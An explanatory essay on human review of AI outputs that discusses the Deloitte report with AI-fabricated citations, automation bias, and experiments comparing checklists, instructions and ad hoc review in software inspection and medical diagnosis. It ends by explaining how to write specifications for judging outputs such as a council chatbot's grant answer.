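# Human review of AI outputs: what checklists and written specifications add to informal judgement

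## What human reviewers of AI outputs do, and what they miss

In human review of AI outputs, also called human-in-the-loop validation, a person examines what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The reviewer has the authority to accept, change or reject the output, which might be a clinical note, a treatment plan, a piece of code or a summary of research. Most reviewers read the output and fix what looks wrong, while some follow a written procedure, such as a checklist or a scoring guide. Both groups miss errors, and how many they miss depends on the reviewer, the task and, possibly, the procedure.

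### The Deloitte report of 2025

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to examine the IT system behind its automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, was published on the department's website. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read it there and found a reference to a nonexistent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. Paoli reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) that Rudge had never heard of the book and thought it sounded preposterous.

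Rudge went on to find up to 20 errors, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. An invented quotation from a federal court judge troubled him most, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released under freedom-of-information law show that one of Crawford's two non-existent books appeared on five separate pages. Another footnote had a real author, a real journal and the right volume, but a false title, and the journalist who wrote to the department complained that the real article makes a different argument from the one Deloitte had used it for. That error is harder to catch than an invented book, because a checker who looked up the volume and found an article by that author might well have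 looked no further.

In a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used generative AI at the end of their work on this document to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They had also used an AI tool, with the client's consent, to analyse computer code. The staff had been trained on the importance of reviewing outputs against source materials. They did review the output, and "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive gave a different account in a letter of apology, taking responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the review fell short of the one that the firm's policy required. Neither letter describes what the reviewers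 checked.

The errors could be found on review. After a journalist named four bad citations, Deloitte went through its government report again and found more. The reference list shrank from 141 works to 127, as Jacobs noted in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte repaid a little over A$97,000. Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood.

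Similar errors have turned up elsewhere. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes a threat report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, and a draft national AI policy that South Africa withdrew because at least six of its 67 sources were invented. A later Deloitte report, on merging universities in Western Australia, also contained invented references, as well as arithmetic errors. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays The Guardian's reporting, the report gave the total of $514 million and $145 million in costs as $399 million, though nobody has shown that AI did the addition. All these cases came to light because an outsider happened to check, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, which would require experiments.

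### The vocabulary of review

"Human review" covers two different jobs. A doctor who reads, corrects and signs an AI-drafted note is checking a single output before use. A hospital that has reviewers read 200 drafted notes before it decides whether to buy the product is judging a whole system on a sample. An error the doctor misses goes straight into the patient's record, while one the hospital's reviewers miss makes their estimate of the system's quality inaccurate.

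As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 of the 200 notes contain a serious error. The reviewers catch 28 of them and wrongly fault 8 of the 160 sound notes, so they report 36 bad notes, or 18%, when the true rate is 20%. Their estimate is close only because the 8 sound notes they faulted partly offset the 12 bad notes they missed.

Reviewers' detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of errors they find, which here is 28 out of 40, or 70%. Their specificity is the share of correct outputs they leave unflagged, which here is 152 out of 160, or 95%. Low specificity means many false alarms. A detection rate means little without the specificity, because a reviewer who flags every note has a perfect detection rate and a specificity of zero. Measuring either requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so researchers often use planted errors, which are mistakes they put into the outputs on purpose.

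Ad hoc review follows no set list of points or order of work. A senior consultant, for example, reads the draft and marks whatever strikes her as odd. Rudge caught the Crawford book in much the same way, and it worked because he knew the field. Someone without his background would have had to think to look the title up.

Structured review follows a written procedure that specifies at least what the reviewer checks. The procedure may be a checklist, which is a list of points the reviewer answers one by one, usually with yes, no or not applicable. For a consulting report, one point might be "Does each cited work exist?" and another "Does each quotation match the court judgment word for word?" A rubric is a scoring guide that lists criteria and what earns each score. On sourcing, a report might earn two points if every source supports the claim attached to it, one point if all the sources are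 real but some do not support the claim, and none if any source is invented. A specification is a statement, written before anyone judges the output, of what a correct output must and must not contain. Before using the AI tool on the footnotes, Deloitte's team could have specified that the finished list must contain every work on the team's own source list and no others.

A procedure can fix more than the points to check:

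- the order of work, for example opening the cited source before reading the sentence that relies on it;
- the number of reviewers, and whether they work independently of each other;
- a rule for combining their answers, such as a majority vote, or a veto for any single objector;
- a record of who checked what, and when.

The Deloitte correspondence shows why a record of checks is useful. In September the department asked the firm for a publishable statement of how it had verified the citations. Deloitte replied with a list of the corrections and said that its chief risk officer had directed a new review, but it did not explain how anyone had verified a citation. With a simple log of which sources someone had opened, the firm could have answered the question.

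Checklists, second readers and sign-off forms tend to be introduced together, which makes studies of structured review hard to interpret. If a hospital adds all three and its detection rate rises, the increase may be due to the checklist or to the second reader, who costs much more.

### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors in human work too, but reviewing a machine's work adds the risk of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It takes two forms: missing a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a pilot overlooks a fault, and following the system's bad advice, as when a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation.

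A stricter measure of the second form counts the cases in which a person judges correctly, then sees a wrong output and switches to it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, takes up this measure from an earlier proposal. The measure separates automation bias from ordinary mistakes, but it only works if the reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the machine's. By that standard, nobody can say whether automation bias had anything to do with the Deloitte footnotes. The reviewers may have trusted the tool or just been in a hurry to publish.

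Sources disagree on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) lists it among the conditions that make automation bias most dangerous, but *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others.

It is also unclear how far automation bias extends to professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them work in which they had no stake or knowledge. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their field. Where experts did show it on realistic tasks, the evidence was much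 weaker. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be lack of effort. However, in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on AI assistance that gave direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors. A one-off test of attentive experts would not detect that decline.

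### The *Bias in the Loop* experiment

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on reviewing itself. The participants were 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", which the participant had to accept or mark as wrong.

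The researchers wrote all the suggestions themselves, without AI, so that they could control where the errors fell. They used four kinds of error, modelled on ones that language models had made on the same kind of task. A figure could come from the wrong year or the wrong scope (emissions accounting separates a company's direct emissions, those from the electricity it buys, and those elsewhere in its supply chain). It could also contain a slip, such as two confused digits, or break one of the rules defining a valid figure, such as the rule that it must cover the whole company.

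Three factors, each with two settings, gave eight conditions, and the researchers assigned people to them at random:

- Participants who marked a figure as wrong either had to type in the right one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

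Performance on the other seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one, was what counted.

Having to type a correction made people mark fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors and interpret them as a sign of reduced engagement. Yet overall accuracy was slightly higher in this group, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), and did not differ once the researchers controlled for demographics, attitudes and time spent. The extra typing seems to have discouraged people from flagging figures they were unsure about, whether or not those figures were wrong. Whether that is a loss depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, and in a hospital it probably is one. The researchers suggest having one person judge the figures and another type the corrections.

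The other two factors had almost no effect. People who had just seen three wrong suggestions in a row were no better at judging the next seven than people who had seen three correct ones. The bonus slightly increased corrections, but too little to matter, and did not improve accuracy. The bonus was small, and most people could not expect to win it.

Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so a participant could have scored 57% by marking them all as wrong without reading them. The actual participants scored only about ten points higher.

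Detection also varied widely by kind of error. People caught 82% of the digit slips and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of the errors that broke a definition. Judging one correct figure required similar understanding, in this case of two ways to account for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it, and the rest wrongly flagged it as an error. The tutorial explained the rules, and they appeared at the bottom of every screen. These reviewers therefore had something like a specification in front of them the whole time, but no condition in the experiment required them to go through it point by point. It is therefore unknown whether a checklist would have raised the 31%. People who do not understand a rule may answer "yes" to it just as readily as they skip it.

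Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the three factors. A week beforehand, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views found more errors and were more accurate overall, but also raised more false alarms. This comparison was not randomised and more than half the participants had not taken the survey, so scepticism about AI may be a proxy for something else, such as general caution.

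The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment when discussing automation bias, but it is weaker evidence for that than it might appear. Every participant saw a suggestion labelled as AI, and no group read the tables unaided, so we can't tell how many of the errors people would have made alone. The participants were also crowdworkers, who each had ten tables to read and a bonus of at most £0.75 that depended on their answers. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that motivation and bias may differ for experts, and that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to show. The experiment does show that a small change in what reviewers must do can affect both misses and false alarms, and can move them in opposite directions.

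A checklist or specification has to improve on what a competent reviewer does unaided, without taking too much time or raising too many false alarms. The same is true of a second AI system that assists the reviewer. A procedure that does better than a bored crowdworker may not help a competent reviewer like Rudge. Only experiments that compare checklists with unguided review can settle whether it does.

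## Whether to use a checklist: what the experiments show

Hardly any experiments have compared checklists with informal judgement for reviewing AI outputs. The nearest evidence comes from medical diagnosis and from software engineering, where researchers have compared ways of reading a document for faults since the 1990s. In both fields, people examine material that is easy to misjudge, and the researchers know the right answer. Checklists helped in some of these experiments, made no measurable difference in others, and seem to have done harm in one.

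A checklist can help a reviewer in three ways. It can remind her of something she knows but would not have thought of at the time. It can direct her attention, so that she reads for a particular kind of problem and rereads passages she skimmed. It can also set a standard by stating what counts as wrong. Suppose a doctor is checking a discharge letter that an AI system has drafted. The item "Allergies?" is a reminder. An instruction to concentrate on the medication directs her attention, though it doesn't require a checklist. "Every dose must match the chart exactly, with no rounding" sets a standard, which helps even a doctor who would have checked the doses anyway but accepted a rounded one.

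An experiment that compares a checklist with no guidance cannot separate the effect of directing reviewers' attention from the effect of telling them what counts as wrong. One sentence of instruction may do as well as a page of items if the benefit comes from directing attention, but reminding reviewers to look will achieve little if they don't know what counts as wrong.

### Ad hoc, checklist and scenario reading

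In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM turned the reading of code into a formal procedure called inspection. Inspectors later applied it to other documents, including requirements documents, which describe what a planned program must do. Several reviewers search the document independently, then meet to pool the faults they found.

*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested three ways for individual reviewers to search for faults. Some reviewers worked ad hoc, some used a checklist, and others followed scenarios, step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault. Each member of a scenario team looked for something different. One might look only for requirements that nobody could test. The checklist reviewers did no better than the ad hoc reviewers. The scenario reviewers found more faults than either group, doing better on the faults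 their scenarios targeted and no worse on the rest.

That last finding means that, in this experiment, directing reviewers' attention did not make them miss what they had not been told to look for, which is the obvious objection to directing it. But scenarios, unlike checklists, narrow the target, prescribe a method and divide the work within the team, and the comparison does not show which of these differences produced the gain.

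The evidence that scenarios help is also weaker than the evidence that checklists make no difference. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, repeated the comparison independently and got partly different results, but also found no difference between checklist and ad hoc teams. In another experiment, on design diagrams, reviewers with a checklist found 70% of the defects, while those who read from the perspective of a particular user of the document found 69%.

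A later experiment should not be counted as another null result, though the literature has treated it as one. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, Akinola and Osofisan (2009) gave 20 final-year computer science students in Nigeria a 156-line program with 18 planted errors. The students worked online, half with a checklist on the screen. Akinola and Osofisan found no significant difference in the share of errors detected (p = 0.267) and concluded that inspectors could use either method.

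Akinola and Osofisan's raw results suggest a different conclusion. The ten students without a checklist found 45.6% of the errors on average, and the ten with one found 33.3%. Akinola and Osofisan sorted each group of ten into notional teams of one, two, three and four people, averaged the scores within each team, and tested one group's four averages against the other's. This discards most of the information, and it gives the student in the team of one as much weight as all four students in the largest team. A standard t-test on the 20 individual scores favours working without the checklist, with a p-value of about 0.005.

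One small class of beginners is weak evidence that checklists do harm, but the same table suggests how they might. Students with a checklist spent 42 minutes on the program and those without one spent 59, while both groups found roughly one error every seven minutes. The checklist users apparently read just as well but stopped sooner. Perhaps they felt they had finished the job when they reached the end of the list, but nobody asked them why they stopped.

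### The *Less is More* experiment

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating the effect of attention from the effect of a checklist. The researchers recruited 150 people online, most of them working software engineers, and asked them to review 160 lines of code that registered users of a web service. The code contained two planted security flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

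The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to four groups. One group received only a general request to review the code. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The remaining two groups received the same security instruction plus a checklist, and answered yes, no or irrelevant to each item. The longer checklist had 22 items, which the researchers selected from a list of 78 published by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security. The shorter one had seven items, all relevant to the code in question. Both checklists included items relevant to the two flaws.

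| Guidance | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General request only | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security instruction and 22-item list | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security instruction and 7-item list | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The last percentage in the table corrects a slip in the paper, which prints 61% for 28 out of 41.

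Nearly all the improvement came with the instruction. Across the two flaws, reviewers given only the instruction detected 54%, and those also given a checklist detected 55%. Braz and colleagues say that instructed developers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of detection rates. The uninstructed reviewers had 66 chances to find a flaw (33 people, two flaws each) and succeeded 8 times, or 12%. The other three groups together succeeded 127 times out of 234, or 54%. Instructed reviewers were therefore about four and a half times as likely to find a flaw, which is still a very large effect for an instruction of a couple of sentences.

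Braz and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment on writing code, in which 40 computer science students built a system that stored passwords. None of the 20 students who were told nothing about security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of the 20 who were explicitly told to do so tried to.

The finding about the lists is much less precise. After adjusting for experience and other differences, the researchers estimated that the seven-item list multiplied the odds of spotting MD5 by 1.3, relative to the instruction alone, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to about 4. For reviewers who would otherwise spot it 61% of the time, that range corresponds to a detection rate between 41% and 86%. A checklist could therefore help considerably or even hinder reviewers, and an experiment of this size might well miss either effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed 143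 participants to test the effect of the instruction. They had 117 for the comparison of lists, which left out the uninstructed group.

The reviewers' written comments afterwards are more informative than the estimate. When asked why the checklist had not helped them find MD5, most said they lacked the knowledge. "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable", one explained, adding that it had seemed a good choice. The item had reminded him to check the right line, but he approved it. An item that set a standard, such as "Passwords must not be hashed with MD5", would have required much less knowledge. Other reviewers already knew about MD5 and didn't need the item. A few admitted to reading the list after the review, or to ignoring it.

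The checklist helped some reviewers, particularly with the logged password, a flaw that takes no special knowledge to spot once one looks at the line. One reviewer had overlooked what the program was writing to the log, but went back to check after seeing the item on the checklist. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 called it helpful, although ten of them said they could have found the flaws without it.

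The loss of participants limits what an organisation can conclude from the experiment. Of the 522 people who opened the study, 357 did not finish, and the researchers discarded another 15. Those who stayed were presumably more patient than the average reviewer, and patient people may benefit less from a checklist. A long checklist could also have caused some people to quit. The groups that finished were similar in size, which is evidence against this, but Braz and colleagues report only the total number of drop-outs, not the number in each group.

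They also measured only whether reviewers found the two flaws, not how many false alarms they raised, so we can't tell whether the instruction made reviewers better at judging the code or just more likely to object. And because the researchers had removed every other problem from the code, the experiment could not show whether looking for security flaws makes reviewers overlook other problems, such as a miscalculated total. Porter and colleagues' results for scenario reviewers suggest that this effect can be small, but those reviewers had a different task and a different aid.

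### Novice reviewers

Finding security flaws takes some expertise, and checklists might be more useful to new reviewers who have no routine of their own. Two experiments are relevant to this question, but both are hard to interpret.

An experiment published in 2022 involved 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom did not regularly review code. Each reviewed one small change to a program and two large ones. A third of them worked without a checklist, and a third had an 18-item checklist. The rest used software that guided them through the code piece by piece with the same checklist, and they had to tick the relevant items for each piece before moving on.

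The guided version seemed to help with the small change, and the plain checklist with the more difficult of the large ones. The researchers suggest that step-by-step guidance suits short reviews but becomes oppressive in long ones, where people need the freedom to move around. This is plausible, and the guided reviewers did take about half an hour longer than the others, but the data provide little support for it. Reviewers found 12.5% of the defects in the small change and 2.4% in the difficult one. The benefit of the guided version disappeared once the researchers accounted for stress, time spent and mental effort. They also ran many comparisons and used a 10% significance threshold for some results.

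The more useful finding is that the developers struggled to understand large changes. After each review they answered questions about what the code did, and on the two large changes they got fewer than half right. A checklist is unlikely to help a reviewer who does not understand what she is reading. The same may be true when an AI-written legal memo or statistical analysis is beyond the reviewer's competence.

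Strickroth (2026), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, studied first-semester programming students in Munich who reviewed each other's homework. The analysis covers 622 reviews. In each round, chance decided whether a student had no support, the results of automated tests, a model solution or a checklist. For the four exercises on which a program could test whether the code worked, the results for overall correctness were as follows:

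| Support | Faulty work recognised as faulty | Correct work recognised as correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 93% |
| Test results | 38% | 98% |
| Model solution | 30% | 89% |
| Checklist | 45% | 89% |

These columns show the detection rate and the specificity. The checklist group has the highest detection rate, and Strickroth recommends checklists for that reason, but the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant. The groups also reviewed different mixes of exercises. Judging by the number of reviews per exercise, nearly half of the reviews done without support came from the first exercise, for which nobody had a checklist. If faults in that exercise were unusually hard or easy to see, the 12-point gap partly reflects the difference in exercises.

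Checklists made students take longer. The median review took 286 seconds with a checklist and 169 seconds without support. It is unclear whether students spent the additional two minutes reading the code or reading the checklist. One checklist item for an exercise on book numbers was that the validity checks "are correct and cover all cases", which a student can only judge by doing the whole review.

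Asking reviewers which aid they would like may not identify the most effective one. Of the 23 students who answered a question about their preference, ten chose the model solution, more than chose any other aid, and the most common reason was that it made them more certain. Yet the model solution had the lowest detection rate in the table. In the 35 reviews where the student had downloaded the files, and so could run the code, the student judged overall correctness accurately 83% of the time, against 59% in the other reviews. The students who downloaded the files were no doubt keener, but the gap is larger than any that Strickroth found between the kinds of support.

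### Lists in medical diagnosis

A list of possible diagnoses works more purely by reminding than a code-review checklist does, because each item is itself a possible answer. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) used such lists in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* to study what happens when the list is incomplete.

Researchers had 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients, all with shortness of breath. For each patient, a student could call up any of 30 test results, such as an X-ray or a recording of heart sounds, before naming a diagnosis. A control group did only this. A second group also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third group had the same instruction plus a printed list of 17 possible causes, which contained the right diagnosis for three of the six patients and omitted it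 for the other three. Half of this group had a second version of the list, which covered the three patients the first version omitted and left out the other three, so that differences between the patients would cancel out. The researchers warned the students that the right diagnosis might be missing from the list.

The control group was right 49% of the time, and the group that wrote down its own alternatives was right 53% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with the printed list were right in 75% of the cases where the list contained the correct answer and in 43% of those where it did not.

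Students therefore gained little from a general instruction to think of alternatives, but a lot from seeing the right one named. In their notes, students who had to produce their own list wrote down the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases, compared with 89% when a printed list contained it. The printed list reminded them of a disease they knew but had not thought of. Even with that list, they chose the correct diagnosis in only 75% of cases, because the name of a disease gives no standard for deciding whether a patient has it.

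Taken at face value, the averages show a gain of 26 points over the control group when a list includes the answer and a loss of 6 points when it does not. A list would then improve results overall if it included the answer in at least about one case in five. The size of the loss is uncertain, though. Kämmer and colleagues' adjusted estimate is a loss of 3 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9.

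It is more troubling that students with a printed list rated their confidence about ten points higher than the control group did, on a scale from 10 to 100 and after adjustment. The rise was as large when the right diagnosis was missing from the list as when it was there. Students with the list also spent longest on the cases in which it was missing, perhaps because they were trying to make a wrong entry fit. In the review of AI outputs, the equivalent would be a new failure mode that is not on the checklist. A reviewer who has answered every item might pass such an output more confidently than one without a checklist.

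Kämmer's students were producing a diagnosis, whereas a reviewer checks an existing answer. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) studied a task closer to review in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, although their participants checked their own answers. Sixteen trainee cardiologists interpreted 12 difficult electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, and then went over each interpretation. They were told simply to check half of the interpretations, and to check the other half by going through six features in turn: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischaemia and intervals.

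The trainees had made an average of 1.5 errors per tracing. They removed 0.27 errors per tracing (about 18%) with the six features and 0.04 (about 3%) with the plain instruction. The researchers subtracted any new mistakes the trainees introduced, so these figures account for false alarms, which most of the other experiments leave out or treat separately.

The list taught these people nothing new, since they had all read tracings for years and knew the six features. Eye tracking showed that they looked at 65% of the tracing's 12 sections with the list and 55% without it, and that their eyes paused 88 times rather than 52. They also took 32 seconds rather than 21, and one would expect much of the additional looking from the additional time. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the time alone might explain the benefit. A third group, told only to check for at least 30 seconds, would have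 shown whether it did.

Sibbald and colleagues describe earlier work on a heart simulator in which a checklist helped doctors correct their diagnoses only if they could examine the simulator again. Going through the items from memory did not help. So reviewers of AI outputs should use a checklist while they can still open the source material. If they complete it after closing the file, they have to rely on memory, as some of Braz's reviewers did when they read the list at the end.

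All of this evidence comes from simulations and exercises. In *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019) searched for interventions that clinicians had tried with real patients, and kept 26 of 2,431 articles. The few on checklists were small, including one with a sample of 15. Radiotherapy departments have run experiments on checking treatment plans for planted errors, which is closer to reviewing AI outputs, but those are also tests rather than routine care.

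### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that almost any theory could fit some of the results, but three explanations are specific enough to test.

Kämmer and colleagues provide the best evidence that it matters whether a checklist names the error that is present, because the same students did well or badly according to whether the right diagnosis was on their list. But Braz and colleagues' lists also covered the errors that were present, and they had no detectable effect. The two results are compatible if naming an error helps only when the reviewer would recognise it once she looked. A medical student who reads "pneumonia" can recall what pneumonia looks like and compare it with the patient. A developer who reads an item about weak algorithms but believes MD5 is a strong one would not recognise its use as an error.

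A checklist can also work without naming errors. Sibbald's listed six features to look at and did not mention what the trainees had got wrong. It worked because those features cover most of what a tracing can show. A cardiologist can draw up such a list in advance, but this is harder for a free-form research summary, in which an AI system may have misread a table, merged two studies or left out the only trial that disagreed. Sibbald and colleagues similarly consider checklists of this sort ill suited to a patient with general fatigue, where nobody can say beforehand which facts will matter.

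**Less experienced reviewers did not consistently gain more from checklists in these experiments.** Checklists helped medical students and trainee cardiologists, made no measurable difference for professional developers, and were associated with worse results among Akinola and Osofisan's students. But Braz and colleagues cite another experiment in which undergraduates with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms. Sibbald and colleagues report that in their earlier study, a checklist removed a similar proportion of errors at every level of expertise, and experts gained less in absolute terms because they had fewer errors to remove.

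A checklist item seems to help when the reviewer has the particular knowledge it calls for but is failing to use it. Reviewers who lack that knowledge cannot answer the item, and those who already apply it by habit do not need it. For example, the two security engineers who tried out Braz's materials read the code before they looked at the list, and pointed out both flaws. General experience is probably the wrong thing to measure, because the same reviewer may benefit from one item and not from the next.

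The crowdworkers in the *Bias in the Loop* experiment were probably at the first extreme. They missed most of the figures that broke a definition, and most of them also rejected a correct figure that depended on a similar rule, which suggests that they had not understood the rules. If so, a checklist would have helped them no more than the item about algorithms helped the developer who trusted MD5.

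**Whether the comparison group knew what to look for** explains more of the disagreement than the other two factors. Braz and colleagues found that lists added nothing measurable when the comparison group was already focused on security. Sibbald and colleagues found a substantial benefit, but their comparison group was only told to check. Without their instruction-only group, Braz and colleagues would have compared 12% with 55% and reported a large benefit from checklists.

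Strickroth's results also fit, because the review form required all the students, including those without support, to rate each piece of homework for syntax, completeness, readability and clarity. The "no support" group therefore had a short rubric, and the checklist was being compared with that. Akinola and Osofisan's experiment is the exception, because their ad hoc reviewers had no guidance and did better than those with a checklist. But those students knew they were looking for bugs in a program that handled matrices, so a checklist had less to add than it would for reviewers given a general request to review code that happened to contain a security flaw.

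For an organisation deciding whether to introduce a checklist, the relevant comparison is therefore with how its own reviewers work now. If they are told little more than "please check the AI's draft before it goes out", Braz's uninstructed group is the closest match, and there is a great deal to gain from telling them which errors matter. This takes a one-sentence instruction and an afternoon's work. A checklist would also tell them which errors matter, and might appear to work for that reason alone. If the reviewers already know what to look for, the further gain from a checklist is uncertain and depends on whether it includes things they would recognise but tend to forget.

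### The defence of checklists

The simplest of several replies that supporters of checklists can make to the null results is that failing to detect a benefit doesn't show there is none. This is plainly right for Braz and colleagues' lists, because the margin of error was wide, and most of the other experiments were smaller. But it only justifies running larger experiments. It isn't a reason to adopt a checklist in the meantime, since one could use the same figures to argue that the lists did harm.

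A second reply is that the lists were at fault. Akinola and Osofisan complain that checklist items are often too general, and give the example "Is the inspected artifact correct?" To answer that, a reviewer has to do the entire review without help from the list. The Braz experiment was a fair test of this defence, because the researchers wrote its seven-item list for that piece of code, knowing which flaws were in it, which no real organisation could hope to do. The list still produced no clear gain. Better-written items might have helped, particularly items that set a standard, but that would mean it is not enough for a list to be relevant and short.

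Others point out that people did not use the lists properly. Some of Braz's reviewers turned to the list too late, and the Indian developers said they would have needed more time to get used to theirs. Training would probably help. But the researchers had asked reviewers to work through every item, and their software warned anyone who tried to leave one unanswered, which is as much enforcement as most workplaces manage. An organisation deciding whether to use a checklist has to consider its effect on all reviewers, including those who won't use it conscientiously.

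The most persuasive defence of checklists is that these experiments test the wrong situation. Each reviewer had one short session, with the instructions fresh in mind. Forgetting is more of a problem by the 200th clinical note, months after the manager's email about wrong doses. A list that appears beside every note might then keep the reviewer's attention where a single instruction would not, but none of the experiments can show whether it would. Strickroth's students did review homework over a whole semester, but the study randomly reassigned their support in each round, so it did not follow anyone through months of work with a checklist. The only hint is discouraging. More than half of the Indian developers had already worked over eight hours when they started, and neither kind of checklist helped them much, though the code may have been too hard.

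If this defence is correct, it supports something shorter than the usual checklist. A single line at the top of the review screen, such as "Check every dose against the chart", would also remind the reviewer of the instruction each time, and would take only a few seconds per note. A 22-item list at five seconds an item takes nearly two minutes per note, or more than six hours over 200 notes. To justify those hours, researchers would need to give one group of reviewers the line and another the list, and follow both for several months.

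## Writing down what counts as a correct output

A reminder such as "Check every dose against the chart" works because the chart gives the right dose. Most AI outputs have no such reference, and two careful reviewers can agree on every fact in a text and still disagree about whether it is acceptable. Writing a specification means settling that disagreement before the review starts.

### A chatbot answer without a deadline

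In a column for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that explains correctly who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right, while another fails it because anyone who relied on it could miss the deadline. Reading the answer more carefully would not resolve their disagreement, because they are applying different standards. Tallam argues that someone in authority must decide what the chatbot is supposed to help people do before anyone counts passes and failures.

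Suppose the scheme is a council's grant for home insulation. It is open to homeowners with a household income below £30,000 whose house dates from before 1990, and applications close on 31 March. A resident asks the chatbot whether she can get the grant. The council's original aim was "accurate and helpful answers", which both reviewers could cite to support their judgements. The scheme's manager replaces it with the narrower aim that a resident who reads only this answer can tell whether she qualifies and can apply in time.

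The manager can now work out the details by imagining what the resident does next. She needs all three conditions to tell whether she qualifies, and she needs the closing date and the place to apply so that she can apply in time. The same exercise shows what the output must not contain. An invented fourth condition might put off someone who is eligible, and a promise of payment might lead the resident to hire a builder before the council has approved anything.

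The manager also grades the failures. A failure is critical if the resident could lose money or miss the grant, major if she would have to look the information up elsewhere, and minor if it would only irritate her.

| Requirement | Where the reviewer checks it | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| States all three conditions correctly | Scheme rules, section 2 | Critical |
| Gives the closing date of the current round | Council's grants page, on the day of the review | Critical |
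| Explains where to apply | Council's grants page | Major |
| Adds no condition that is not in the rules | Scheme rules, section 2 | Critical |
| Does not promise payment | Scheme rules, section 5 | Critical |
| Uses no unexplained official terms | The reviewer's own reading | Minor |

By this specification the original answer fails, however well it explains the eligibility rules.

The middle column matters because a reviewer without a named source will rely on memory. Tallam mentions a reply in flawless Hindi that cites a procedure replaced three months earlier. A reviewer who had learned the old procedure would probably approve the reply.

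Reviewers will be unable to decide some points. The grants page might give 31 March as the closing date while the application form gives 28 March. If the reviewer has to answer yes or no, she will guess, and nobody will know that she guessed. The specification should allow "cannot decide", require a note of what is missing, and name the person who will settle the point. The answer does not count as a pass until that person has settled it.

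The remedy depends on the cause. Tallam advises correcting a reviewer who missed a date, but updating the rubric and rechecking earlier batches if the rubric left out the deadline. If the resident never mentioned whether she owns her home, the chatbot should have asked her, and the specification can also require it to ask.

### Yes/no criteria, graded rubrics and error weights

The requirements in the table are yes/no criteria. Reviewers can apply them quickly, and developers can see from a failed one what to fix. Yes/no criteria are less suitable for matters of degree. If a research summary contains 40 claims and the criterion is "Every claim has a source that supports it", a summary with one unsupported claim gets the same "no" as a summary with 20.

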